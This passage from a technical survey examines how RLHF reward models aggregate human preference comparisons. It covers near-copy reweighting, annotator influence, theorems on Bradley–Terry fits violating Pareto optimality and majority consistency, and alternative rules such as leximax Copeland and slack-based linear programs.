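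Merging exact copies before the fit solves the problem for exact copies only. For near-copies, Procaccia and colleagues propose a reweighted likelihood. Each candidate x gets a weight w(x), equal to the fraction of the space of possible candidates that lies closer to x than to any other candidate in the data. The comparison of a with c then counts in proportion to w(a)w(c), and the penalty on a's squared utility in proportion to w(a). Take the unit square with candidates at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), whose weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the last one at (0.9, 1) gives

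| Candidate | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The two similar candidates now share roughly the weight that one had before. The fit ranks candidates by their average win rate against the others, weighted by w. Procaccia and colleagues prove that if voters' utilities vary smoothly with the features, adding a close enough copy of a candidate changes the fitted utilities by an arbitrarily small amount.

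The researchers tested both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a language model, which also simulated three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, the topic with the highest average reward changed from romance to art under the standard fit, while the averages hardly moved under the reweighted fit. The test used one prompt and simulated annotators, and the researchers say it doesn't show how often near-copies cause trouble in practice. Reweighting also makes the result depend less on which candidates are in the data and more on how the analyst defines the space of possible candidates and measures distance in it. The researchers got similar results with several such spaces.

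### How much each person counts

The Borda equivalence describes the order of the candidates. *Algorithmic Impact* asks instead how much each person benefits from the fitted model. Suppose the model chooses between two options at random, with the fitted probabilities, and the questions it faces in use have the same distribution as those in training. Let z be the difference between the two options' feature vectors, and p_z the share of labels that favour the first option. A pooled fit then satisfies

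$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\sigma(\langle \hat\theta, z \rangle) - \tfrac{1}{2})\, z\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(p_z - \tfrac{1}{2})\, z\bigr]$$

The paper calls the left-hand side the model's impact. Its inner product with a person's weight vector is that person's expected gain over a coin toss. The right-hand side is the impact of a lottery that draws one of the question's annotators at random and follows their answer. So each person's expected gain is the same under the fitted model as under the lottery. Unlike the Borda equivalence, this holds for any number of candidates.

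In the five-voter example, the lottery gives a voter with weights (2, 1) a total gain of 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8 over the three possible questions. The fitted model picks A over B less often than the lottery does and A over C more often, but this voter's total gain is still 0.8. A voter with weights (−1, 1) gains 0.2 under both the lottery and the fitted model.

A person's influence is therefore their share of the labels. If the two voters who rank B first each answer twice as many questions as each of the other three, they supply four of every seven labels, and most labels favor B over A. Few projects choose these shares deliberately. They depend on who signs up and how fast each person works.

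When answers are noisy, people who answer more consistently have more influence. Someone who picks a reply 95% of the time pushes the pooled share away from an even split by 45 points times their share of the labels, compared with 10 points times their share for someone who picks it 60% of the time. Annotators can exploit this by answering more decisively than they feel. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that under Bradley–Terry noise, an annotator always gains by exaggerating. If answers are noiseless, nobody can gain by misreporting.

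That last result differs from Siththaranjan and colleagues' warning that the Borda count gives annotators an incentive to lie, because the two papers assume different uses of the fitted model. Suppose a system always returns the candidate with the highest utility. If one of the three voters who rank A first falsely puts C above B, B's Borda count falls from 7 to 6 and ties with A's. If two of them do so, A wins. But if the system answers at random with the fitted probabilities, each such lie lowers the liar's total gain by 0.2, because the system then picks C over B more often. RLHF trains a language model towards high reward, which brings it closer to the first case. The closer it gets, the less a person's influence resembles their share of the labels. For example, a system that always returns B never gives the voters who prefer A their first choice, even though they supply 60% of the labels.

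*Algorithmic Impact* shows that a designer who knows who gave each answer could make the pooled fit match any weighted average of the individual weight vectors by weighting each person's labels differently from question to question. This isn't possible without identities. Maximizing total utility doesn't protect everyone. In the paper's analysis of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, some people did worse than a coin toss under the pooled fit, and some did so even under the model with the highest total utility.

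### When the fit follows the majority, and whether it should

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an unrestricted fit never ranks b above a if a beats b more often than it loses to b, and has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other candidate. If the winner of each majority comparison has the better record in this sense, the fit ranks every pair as the majority does. We would expect this condition to hold if people broadly agreed and differed mostly through noise. The five voters don't meet it, because A beats B but does worse than B against C.

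Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under a mild technical condition, a single model fitted to many people's comparisons ranks candidates by expected utility if people's deviations from the average utility are independent across candidates and have the same distribution for each. Lapses of attention may produce such deviations, but differences in taste usually won't, because a feature that divides people, such as technical detail, widens the spread of utilities only for the candidates that have it.

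How often the fit disagrees with the majority depends on the data. Noothigattu and colleagues drew random results for three candidates, always with a consistent majority ranking. The Bradley–Terry fit failed to return that ranking in 16.6% of cases, which matches the one in six that the Borda equivalence implies, and the Thurstone–Mosteller fit failed in 17.8%. Real opinions are not uniformly random, so these figures are weak evidence of how often actual reward models contradict a majority.

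Noothigattu and colleagues consider such cases reasonable. In their main example, a beats b and c by 3 to 2 each, and b beats c by 10 to 1. The fit puts b first. They accept overriding the narrow majority for a over b in order to respect the strong preference for b over c. However, a score of 10 to 1 shows that nearly everyone agrees, not that anyone cares a great deal. All five voters in the running example prefer B to C, but some of them may barely notice the difference.

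A better argument for the Borda count is that if two groups each put a above b by Borda count, so does the combined electorate, because the counts add up. A Bradley–Terry fit has the same property when people in both groups compare every pair equally often and the utilities are unrestricted, so the reversal in the merged data above could not happen under those conditions. Among rules that take rankings as input, only the positional scoring rules, which give points for each place in a ranking, have this property, and none of them satisfies pairwise majority consistency. A designer who insists on pairwise majority consistency must therefore accept that the combined result can reverse an order on which two groups agree.

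## How a fitted linear model can reverse a unanimous preference

When utilities can take any values and people compare every pair equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the alternatives in the same order as the Borda count, so it never reverses a unanimous preference. This guarantee fails when utilities must be linear in the features, and replacing Bradley–Terry with another standard loss doesn't restore it.

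### The theorem

A loss-based rule chooses the weight vector θ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{ab}\;\ell\bigl(\langle \theta, x_b \rangle - \langle \theta, x_a \rangle\bigr)$$

where n_ab is the number of voters who rank a above b. The function ℓ(s) is the penalty when the candidate that a voter ranked lower leads by s. Bradley–Terry has ℓ(s) = log(1 + e^s), and the hinge loss is max(0, 1 + s).

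Theorem 3.1 of Ge and colleagues places two conditions on ℓ:

- Its infimum is below ℓ(0).
- It is either convex and nondecreasing, or strictly convex.

For every such loss, there are candidates and voters with feasible rankings for which the rule violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency.

The first condition excludes losses such as max(0, s), for which θ = 0 is already optimal and every ranking ties. Almost every loss engineers use meets the second, including the squared loss (1 + s)², which penalizes a lead for being too large as well as too small. A loss that only counts disagreements isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

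The result is surprising because averaging the voters' weight vectors can never reverse a unanimous preference. A fitted weight vector can, because it need not be a weighted average of the voters' vectors.

### A budget of length

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a one-voter example. The voter has weights (0.5, 1), and the candidates are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). Their utilities are 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the voter ranks them a, c, b. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to one voter returns that voter's own ranking. But if θ must have length 1, the best θ is about (0.998, 0.055), which gives c a utility of −0.09 and puts it below b.

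| Comparison | Loss in the voter's own direction, (0.447, 0.894) | Loss at the best θ, (0.998, 0.055) |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 0.494 | 0.314 |
| a over c | 0.512 | 0.289 |
| c over b | 0.671 | 0.741 |
| Total | 1.677 | 1.344 |

Candidates b and c are so close together that no θ of length 1 can separate their utilities by more than 0.14. Ranking them correctly therefore reduces the loss very little. Candidate a is far from both, and increasing θ's weight on the first feature widens a's lead in two comparisons. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the length limit as a budget that the fit uses where differences are long or where many comparisons point the same way.

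The reversal disappears if θ may be longer than about 4.3. The best θ then puts c above b, because a's lead is already so large that extending it further gains almost nothing.

Nobody imposes such a limit in an ordinary fit, but disagreement among voters has the same effect. If everyone prefers a to b, the loss on that pair keeps falling as a's lead grows. If 60% prefer a and 40% prefer b, the loss per voter is

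$$0.6\,\log(1 + e^{-s}) + 0.4\,\log(1 + e^{s})$$

where s is now a's lead. This is smallest at s = ln 1.5 = 0.41 and rises without limit on either side. Each disputed pair therefore holds back the length of θ along its own difference vector. If the disputed differences span all the dimensions, θ cannot grow in any direction, and a unanimous preference between two similar candidates has to compete for what length there is.

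### Six candidates

The proof of the theorem starts with three candidates, P = (2, 1), Q = (1, 1) and R = (0, 0). A share p of the voters rank them P, Q, R and the rest rank them R, Q, P. A linear model can produce any differences in utility between three candidates that are not on a line, so the linear form does not restrict the fit here. Under Bradley–Terry with p = 0.6, the best weights are about (0.27, 0). The second weight is zero because the fit gives P the same lead over Q as Q has over R, and only the first feature separates P from Q.

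Each candidate then gets a near-copy. P′ and Q′ lie a small distance ε to the left of P and Q. R′ lies ε to the left of R and δε above it, with δ between 0 and 1. One group now ranks the six candidates in the order P, P′, Q, Q′, R′, R, and the other ranks them in the order R′, R, Q′, Q, P′, P. The groups disagree on 14 of the 15 pairs, but every voter prefers R′ to R.

The rest is a continuity argument:

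1. At ε = 0 the copies coincide with the originals. The loss is then four times the three-candidate loss plus a constant, so the best weights are the same as before.
2. At those weights, moving left lowers a candidate's utility by more than moving up raises it. A point slightly to the left of R and slightly above it therefore scores below R.
3. As ε rises from zero, the best weights change only gradually. For small enough ε they still put R above R′, against every voter.

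The larger group's ranking is also the majority ranking and is feasible, so the fitted model violates pairwise majority consistency on the same profile. For losses with several minimizers, Ge and colleagues use Berge's maximum theorem to show that, for small ε, every minimizer stays close to one of the original minimizers. Any share p between ½ and 1 works for Bradley–Terry, but the proof requires p to be more than two-thirds for the hinge loss.

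A numerical case shows that ε doesn't have to be tiny. Take five voters, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5:

| Candidate | Features | Utility for the three voters with weights (1, 3) | Utility for the two voters with weights (−1, 0) | Fitted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| P′ | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| Q | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| Q′ | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| R′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
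| R | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fitted weights are about (0.22, 0.09). They agree with the majority on all 14 disputed pairs and get only the unanimous one wrong.

### A correction to the proof

The published proof by Ge and colleagues contains a small error in the weight vector of the larger group, which it gives as (1, 1). Under those weights, R′ has utility (δ − 1)ε, which is negative when δ is below 1, so a voter with these weights would rank R′ last. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the vector is wrong and that the proof can be repaired, but they do not give a replacement vector.

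Weights of (1, K) work for any K above 1/δ. The six utilities, from P to R in the group's order, are then

$$2 + K,\quad 2 + K - \varepsilon,\quad 1 + K,\quad 1 + K - \varepsilon,\quad \varepsilon(\delta K - 1),\quad 0$$

The first four are in the right order whenever ε is below 1. The fifth is positive exactly when K > 1/δ, and it stays below the fourth because εδK is less than K. In the table, δ = 0.5 and K = 3. The loss depends on the voters' rankings, not on the weights that produce them, so the rest of the proof is unchanged and the theorem still holds.

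Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, keeps the weights (1, 1) but sets δ = 2. This works for Bradley–Terry because the second weight in the three-candidate fit is zero, so the height of R′ hardly matters. The general proof keeps δ small because the second weight might be positive for losses with several minimizers. Rawat simulated the δ = 2 version with noisy answers and 30 random seeds. Collecting more answers of the same kind made the fit more likely to reverse the unanimous preference, and at 2,000 comparisons per pair it did so in every run.

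### How much a reversal costs, and how often it happens

In the table, the reversed pair is nearly a tie. The three voters' gap between R′ and R is 1% of their gap between P and R, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 it could not exceed 5% for any K. The two candidates are also at the bottom of the fitted order, so a system that returns the best candidate would return P either way. In Rawat's simulation, too, the fit and a rule that respects unanimity put the same candidate first.

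The error can also occur at the top of the ranking. If we multiply all six feature vectors by −1, every voter's ranking reverses and the fitted weights stay the same. The fit now puts the mirror image of R′ first, although all five voters prefer the mirror image of R. Training can then turn a small difference in reward into a large change in relative probability. In the standard setup that Halpern and colleagues describe, training multiplies a reply's original probability by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is its reward and β measures how strongly training favours high reward. The rewards here differ by only 0.018, but with β = 100, training multiplies the ratio of the worse reply's probability to the better one's by nearly six.

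The theorem establishes that a bad case exists for every loss of this kind, but not how likely one is. Ge and colleagues chose the candidates' positions to produce the failure, and they describe their results as theoretical. There is some evidence on how often real data look like this. Nasipuri and colleagues fit a linear Bradley–Terry model in an experiment with 500 questions, and it reversed about 2% of the unanimous pairs. That figure does not show why each pair was reversed, and some reversals may have been unavoidable for any linear model.

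### Principles as voters

Unanimity is rare in a large group. If each voter independently prefers the same reply with probability 95%, a hundred voters all prefer it only 0.6% of the time, but three voters do so 86% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore argue that Pareto optimality matters most when the voters are a few written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, a model compares two replies using principles from a written list. If helpfulness and harmlessness are the voters, violating Pareto optimality means giving a higher reward to a reply that is both less helpful and more harmful. Hollender and Kraiczy also consider a single direction in the embedding a more realistic representation of a principle than of a person.

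This approach doesn't remove the problem of aggregation. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by aggregating principles, and that someone still has to use discretion when those principles conflict.

Hollender and Kraiczy construct an example in which a fitted linear model badly misrepresents two principles. The simplest version has four replies. Suppose the first feature is helpfulness and the second is harmlessness, and that two-thirds of the votes follow the first and one-third follow the second.

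| Reply | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1.88 | −2.75 | 0.88 |
| F | 1.52 | −2.04 | 0.52 |
| O | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| O′ | δ | δ | about −2δ |

O′ is slightly more helpful and slightly more harmless than O, so both principles favour it. They disagree about every other pair. For small enough δ, the Bradley–Terry weights are close to (−1, −1), so the reward falls when a reply becomes more helpful or more harmless.

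The reversal happens because the replies lack variety. The directions from O to F and from O to G differ by about two degrees. The comparisons therefore show clearly how the reward should change when helpfulness rises and harmlessness falls, but they contain hardly any information about how it should change when both rise. With so little constraint on the second case, the fit matches the leads of F and G exactly, and O′ is too close to O to prevent this. Regressions on strongly correlated predictors can give a coefficient the wrong sign for a similar reason.

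### Richer reward functions

A natural response is to attribute the reversal to the model's linearity and fit a more flexible function. Hollender and Kraiczy tested two families of functions while keeping the voters' utilities linear. They assumed that the loss is strictly convex, bounded below and increasing at zero, as the Bradley–Terry loss is.

The first family consists of polynomials in the features of degree at most k, for some fixed k. Two features and three voters are again enough to violate both axioms. The construction extends the four-reply example by placing k + 1 candidates on each of k parallel lines, positioned so that −x − y gives each candidate its ideal reward. A polynomial of degree at most k that is zero at k + 1 points of a line is zero on the whole line, and one that is zero on all k lines and at O is zero everywhere. So −x − y is the only polynomial in the family that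 matches the ideal rewards. The higher degree therefore doesn't help, and by continuity the fit still puts O above O′.

The second family is neural networks with one hidden layer of k units, for any fixed k ≥ 2. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and replaces negative values with zero, so the network's output is made of flat pieces that meet along lines. A network with k units has at most 1 + k + k(k − 1)/2 pieces. The construction puts three times that many candidates in each of k strips, so some piece must contain three candidates from the same strip. Three points not on a line determine the slope of a flat piece, which is how the candidates force every optimal network to slope downwards in both features near the unanimous pair. The parameters must stay within a finite bound, which is set large enough to allow the network used in the proof.

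| Size of the model | Candidates in the construction |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 1 | 4 |
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 8 |
| Polynomial of degree 10 | 112 |
| Network with 2 hidden units | 27 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 1,683 |
| Network with 4,096 hidden units | about 100 billion |

In both results, the designer fixes the model's size before the candidates are chosen. If the candidates are chosen first, a polynomial of high enough degree can give them any rewards, and a Bradley–Terry fit to complete rankings then respects unanimity again. More flexibility helps on any given set of candidates, but no fixed amount is enough for every set. The table suggests that large networks may be hard to defeat in practice, although smaller counterexamples than those listed could exist. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers of fixed size.

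### Better data

If long and common differences influence the fit most, researchers could try to make the differences equally long and equally common. In the table of six candidates, dividing each difference vector by its length before computing the loss doesn't change any voter's preferences, but it changes the fitted weights to about (0.03, 0.92). R′ then ranks above R, and the fit agrees with the majority on every pair. Even with equal lengths, the reversal returns if researchers ask about R and R′ only a quarter as often as about each of the other pairs. With the original lengths, asking about R and R′ three times as often as about each of the other pairs is enough to prevent the reversal.

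Hollender and Kraiczy prove that, for an idealized dataset in which every difference has length 1 and all directions are equally common, the fitted θ respects every unanimous preference, including preferences about pairs that are not in the data. The result holds for any loss that is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and rising at zero, provided at least two voters have different directions.

The proof rests on symmetry. Because the data look the same from every direction, one voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and on its angle to that voter's weight vector v_i. For a given length, a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Now suppose that the best θ gets a unanimous preference wrong. Then there is a direction x of length 1 with ⟨v_i, x⟩ > 0 for every voter but ⟨θ, x⟩ < 0. Hollender and Kraiczy push θ towards x and adjust it to keep its length. A reflection does the same in one step:

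$$\theta' = \theta - 2\langle \theta, x \rangle\, x, \qquad \langle \theta', v_i \rangle = \langle \theta, v_i \rangle - 2\langle \theta, x \rangle \langle v_i, x \rangle > \langle \theta, v_i \rangle$$

The reflected vector has the same length as θ and a smaller angle to every voter. Every voter's loss is therefore lower, so θ does not minimize the loss. The argument also requires that a minimum exists, which is why the voters cannot all have the same direction, and that the minimum is not at θ = 0, which follows from the assumption that the loss rises at zero.

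For Bradley–Terry, the same symmetry determines the fitted direction exactly. The gradient has one part along θ and another along the sum of the voters' weight vectors, after each vector is scaled to length 1. The two parts cancel only if θ points in the direction of that sum. With perfectly balanced data, a pooled fit therefore has the same direction as the average of the scaled weight vectors, which never reverses a unanimous preference.

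Even when the directions of the differences are uniform, the fit can reverse a unanimous preference if their lengths vary with direction. In the counterexample, whose proof Hollender and Kraiczy completed with the help of GPT-6, vertical differences are slightly longer than horizontal ones. A longer difference needs less weight to produce the same lead, so the fit puts less weight on the second feature. If vertical differences are 10% longer, a θ that should point at 45 degrees points at about 44. This error is enough to cause a reversal when two groups of nearly equal size have almost opposite weights. In the construction, groups with shares of 51% and 49% agree on only about one random comparison in 30,000, and the fit gets some of those wrong. Lengths that vary independently of direction do not cause this problem.

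Researchers can easily scale the differences between feature vectors to equal length, as the six-candidate example shows, but covering all directions equally is hard. They would have to give some comparisons more weight or collect new ones, in an embedding that may have hundreds of dimensions. The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of comparisons, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many would be enough in practice. They also suggest checking whether some directions dominate the normalized differences in a dataset.

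### Why majority consistency still fails

Hollender and Kraiczy wrote in their abstract for a 2026 conference that uniform data "exactly recover the axiomatic guarantees". In the revised paper, they claim more narrowly that balanced data restore Pareto optimality, but that the fit can still violate pairwise majority consistency.

Suppose 51% of voters have weights (1, 0) and 49% have weights (0, 1), and the data are uniform. A Bradley–Terry fit then points in the direction (0.51, 0.49). If the axiom has to hold for every pair of candidates, it requires the direction (1, 0), because any other θ would rank some pair in the opposite order from the larger group. If two voters in a hundred moved from the first group to the second, the axiom would require (0, 1) instead.

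Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this is desirable. They suggest that in many applications a designer might prefer a result that moves gradually between the two groups as their sizes change. If the voters are principles, the axiom would let a principle with 51% of the weight decide every comparison, leaving the other with no influence. A defender of majority rule can reply that every election has such a threshold, and that the axiom is less demanding when the list of candidates is fixed, since any θ that produces the majority's ranking of that list satisfies it. But 49% of the voters may still have no influence on any pair. Respecting unanimity never requires choosing one group over the other, because every weighted average of the voters' weight vectors respects it, including those that give both groups influence.

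## Aggregation rules that keep unanimous and majority preferences

Fitting a linear utility with a convex loss can reverse both unanimous and majority preferences, so Ge and colleagues looked for other rules. The smallest change keeps the loss but replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's preference. This restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. To satisfy both, a rule must also use information about which preferences are unanimous.

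### A loss that counts only majority verdicts

Let 𝓜 be the set of pairs (a, b) for which more than half of the voters rank a above b. The rule minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{maj}}(\theta) = \sum_{(a,b) \in \mathcal{M}} \ell\bigl(\langle \theta, x_b \rangle - \langle \theta, x_a \rangle\bigr)$$

so a vote of 51 to 49 has the same effect as a vote of 100 to 0. Developers often do something similar. Halpern and colleagues report that many of them reduce the answers about each pair to a majority label before they fit a Bradley–Terry model. If utilities can take any values, the fit then follows the Copeland ranking instead of the Borda ranking.

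Theorem 3.6 of Ge and colleagues covers every nondecreasing loss whose infimum is below ℓ(0). Suppose the majority ranking exists and some θ produces it. Scaling up θ brings every term in the sum arbitrarily close to the infimum. Any other ranking gets at least one pair wrong, and the term for that pair is at least ℓ(0). The majority ranking is therefore the only possible output. For the five voters who split 3 to 2 between the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A, any such loss gives A, B, C, whereas the ordinary pooled fit put B first.

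### Why majority verdicts are not enough

The theorem gives no guarantee when the majority ranking is infeasible, and unanimity can then fail. Ge and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.7) that every linear rule that uses only majority verdicts violates Pareto optimality on some profile. This conflict does not arise without features, because the Copeland ranking uses only majority verdicts and never reverses a unanimous preference.

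Their proof has nine candidates, but a similar construction works with five. P1, P2, P3 and P4 have one feature each, at (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and M lies at (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). M's utility is the average of the other four utilities, so no weight vector can rank it first. Now take four electorates of five voters:

| Electorate | Two voters | Two voters | One voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P2, M, P1, P3, P4 | P3, M, P1, P2, P4 | P4, M, P1, P2, P3 |
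| 2 | P1, M, P2, P3, P4 | P3, M, P1, P2, P4 | P4, M, P1, P2, P3 |
| 3 | P1, M, P2, P3, P4 | P2, M, P1, P3, P4 | P4, M, P1, P2, P3 |
| 4 | P1, M, P2, P3, P4 | P2, M, P1, P3, P4 | P3, M, P1, P2, P4 |

Every ranking in the table is feasible, because a voter can give weight 1 to the feature of their favourite and weights 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 to the others, in order of preference.

The majority ranking in all four electorates is M, P1, P2, P3, P4. A rule that uses only majority preferences must therefore return the same ranking for all four, and that ranking must put at least one P candidate above M. In electorate 1, all five voters rank M second and none ranks P1 first, so putting P1 above M contradicts every voter. The same problem arises for P2 in electorate 2, P3 in electorate 3, and P4 in electorate 4.

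The nine-candidate profile of Ge and colleagues has a cycle in its majority preferences, although they describe it as having an infeasible majority ranking. Their proof still works, and the five-candidate version has no cycle.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

Leximax Copeland fills the ranking from the top. Each position goes to the candidate with the highest Copeland score among those that some weight vector can place there. On its own, this method uses only majority verdicts, so the impossibility theorem applies to it. Ge and colleagues add every unanimous preference as a constraint. The algorithm then runs as follows:

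1. Compute the Copeland scores and list the pairs on which all voters agree.
2. For the next open position, take the unplaced candidate c with the highest score. Use a linear program to look for a θ that gives a lead of at least 1 to the preferred candidate in every unanimous pair, to each placed candidate over the next one, to the last placed candidate over c, and to c over every other unplaced candidate.
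3. If such a θ exists, place c. Otherwise test the candidate with the next highest score.
4. Continue until every candidate has a position. The θ from the last successful test produces the final ranking.

In electorate 1, the Copeland scores are 4 for M, 3 for P1, 2 for P2, 1 for P3 and 0 for P4. The only unanimous preference is for M over P1.

| Position | Candidate tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
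| 1 | M | Impossible, because M's utility is the average of the others |
| 1 | P1 | Impossible, because M must rank above P1 |
| 1 | P2 | Placed |
| 2 | M | Placed |
| 3 | P1 | Placed |
| 4 | P3 | Placed, which leaves P4 last |

The output ranking is P2, M, P1, P3, P4. The weights (2, 9, 1, 0) produce it, with utilities 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Without the unanimity constraint, P1 would have come first, against the preferences of all five voters. In electorate 2, which has the same Copeland scores, P1 comes first because the unanimous preferences, M over P2 and P1 over P2, allow this.

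Ge and colleagues prove that the rule has four properties:

- **Pareto optimality** holds because the unanimous preferences are constraints.
- **Pairwise majority consistency** holds because a feasible majority ranking is also the Copeland ranking and respects unanimity, so every test succeeds at the first attempt.
- **Majority consistency** means that a candidate whom more than half of the voters rank first also comes first in the output. Such a candidate has the highest Copeland score. It can take first place because its supporters' own rankings are feasible and respect every unanimous preference.
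- **Winner monotonicity** means that the winner stays first if a voter moves it up. The move cannot raise a rival's Copeland score, and any new unanimous preference it creates is in the winner's favour. Rivals that could not take first place before still cannot.

The algorithm needs at most m(m + 1)/2 linear programs for m candidates, which is 15 for five candidates and about two million for 2,000. This number is polynomial in m, but each program also includes all the unanimous pairs.

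The rule needs only the majority preferences and the unanimous pairs, not complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample. Unanimity is hard to establish from a sample. If 5% of a population disagrees, a random sample of 20 people will still be unanimous 36% of the time. If different people judge different pairs, the preferences that look unanimous may also be impossible to satisfy together, and then the algorithm cannot fill even the first position.

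The guarantees also cover only the candidates in the data. In electorate 1, the weights (1, 8, 0, −1) produce the same ranking as (2, 9, 1, 0), because each candidate's features add up to 1, so subtracting 1 from every weight lowers every utility by 1. All five voters give the fourth feature a positive weight, so they would all prefer a new candidate at (0, 0, 0, 2) to P4. But under (1, 8, 0, −1), the new candidate scores −2 and P4 scores −1. The guarantee that Hollender and Kraiczy proved for balanced data extends to new candidates, but only for unanimous preferences.

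### The Kemeny rule under the linear restriction

The rule of Ge and colleagues lacks separability, which requires that if a rule produces the same ranking for two groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the combined electorate. In their example with seven candidates, the rule ranks a first and b second for each group, but ranks b first for the combined electorate. The Copeland rule also lacks separability in the setting without features.

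The Kemeny rule does have this property. It returns the ranking with the fewest disagreements across all voters and all pairs, and the linear version does the same but considers only feasible rankings. The linear version remains separable because the counts for two groups add up, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency because the majority ranking minimizes disagreement on every pair. But it can violate Pareto optimality, which the ordinary Kemeny rule never does.

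The counterexample has 20 candidates, seven features and six voters. Candidates 1 and 2 form a pair and the other 18 form six groups of three. Everyone agrees on how to order the groups, so only the order within each group matters. That order depends on two weights:

- Candidate 1 ranks above candidate 2 if θ₁ > θ₂.
- The first group of three keeps its usual order if θ₂ > θ₃, the next if θ₃ > θ₄, and so on.
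- The last group keeps its usual order if θ₇ > θ₁.

The seven inequalities form a cycle, so at least one must fail. All six voters rank candidate 1 above candidate 2, and each voter reverses a different group of three. If the collective ranking reverses one of these groups, it contradicts five voters and agrees with one on each of its three pairs, which adds 3 × (5 − 1) = 12 disagreements. Reversing candidates 1 and 2 contradicts all six voters but adds only 6. The linear Kemeny rule therefore ranks candidate 2 above candidate 1, against every voter's preference.

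Ge and colleagues also tried adding the unanimous preferences as constraints, but the rule is then no longer separable. With suitable tie-breaking, the six voters and a second group of three voters produce the same ranking, with candidate 1 on top. One member of the second group prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1, so the constraint no longer applies when the groups merge. Candidate 2 then comes first, even though eight of the nine voters prefer candidate 1.

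Leximax plurality fills positions as leximax Copeland does, but orders candidates by how many voters rank them first. It is separable, but it can violate both main axioms because it ignores how voters rank candidates below first place.

| Linear rule | Pareto optimality | Pairwise majority consistency | Majority's favourite comes first | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality | yes | yes | yes | no |
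| Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes |
| Kemeny subject to Pareto optimality | yes | yes | no | no |
| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes |

### Adding a correction to each candidate

Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality relies on the assumption that every voter's ranking is feasible. Each of those rankings satisfies all the unanimous preferences, so the constraints are compatible. Without the assumption, they may conflict. In the earlier square example, answers A, B, C and D are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the only voter ranks them A, B, C, D, all six pairwise preferences are unanimous, but no θ satisfies them all.

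Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption and let each candidate's utility depart from linearity by its own correction ε_c, which they call slack. Their second linear program, LP2, keeps the total correction as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta,\,\varepsilon} \sum_c |\varepsilon_c| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \langle \theta, x_a - x_b \rangle + \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \ge \eta \;\text{ for } (a,b) \in \mathcal{P}, \qquad -1 \le \theta_j \le 1$$

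Here η is a margin that the analyst chooses, and 𝓟 is a list of unanimous and majority preferences that contains no cycle. Without the limit on the weights, θ could grow until the corrections were negligible in comparison.

With η = 0.1, the voter in the square needs a total correction of 0.4. For example, the weights (0.2, 0.1) and a correction of −0.4 for D give A, B, C and D utilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and −0.1. No smaller total works, because the ranking requires A's utility to exceed D's by at least 0.3 and B's to exceed C's by at least 0.1. The linear parts of A and B always have the same sum as those of C and D, so the whole 0.4 must come from the corrections.

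To build 𝓟, Nasipuri and colleagues order the candidates by how many majority comparisons they lose, fewest first, and drop every majority preference that goes against this order. If the majorities contain no cycle, they drop nothing. This procedure never drops a unanimous preference. If everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b, and any candidate that beats a also beats b, so b has more losses and comes later. A Condorcet winner has no losses and comes first. The number of preferences dropped is at most five times the smallest number whose removal would break every cycle. In a cycle of three candidates with one loss each, tie-breaking determines which preference is dropped.

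An earlier version, LP1, dropped all non-unanimous majority preferences whenever there was a cycle. It could therefore rank a Condorcet winner below other candidates because of a cycle that did not involve the winner. LP2's corrected utilities put any Condorcet winner first and satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, whether or not the voters' rankings are feasible. LP2 also requires only one linear program, with d + 2m variables.

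### Making the linear part more accurate

A new reply has no correction, so a system can score it using only θ. But LP2 is not designed to make the ranking from θ alone accurate. In the square, it could equally return θ = (0, 0) with corrections of 0.15, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.15, whose absolute values also add up to 0.4. Every new reply would then get the same score.

LP3 therefore adds a penalty for the linear part's mistakes. For each preference in 𝓟, let u_ab be the amount by which a's linear lead over b falls short of η, or zero if it doesn't. LP3 minimizes

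$$\sum_c |\varepsilon_c| + \lambda \sum_{(a,b) \in \mathcal{P}} u_{ab}$$

under the same constraints. A larger λ puts more emphasis on the linear part and accepts larger corrections.

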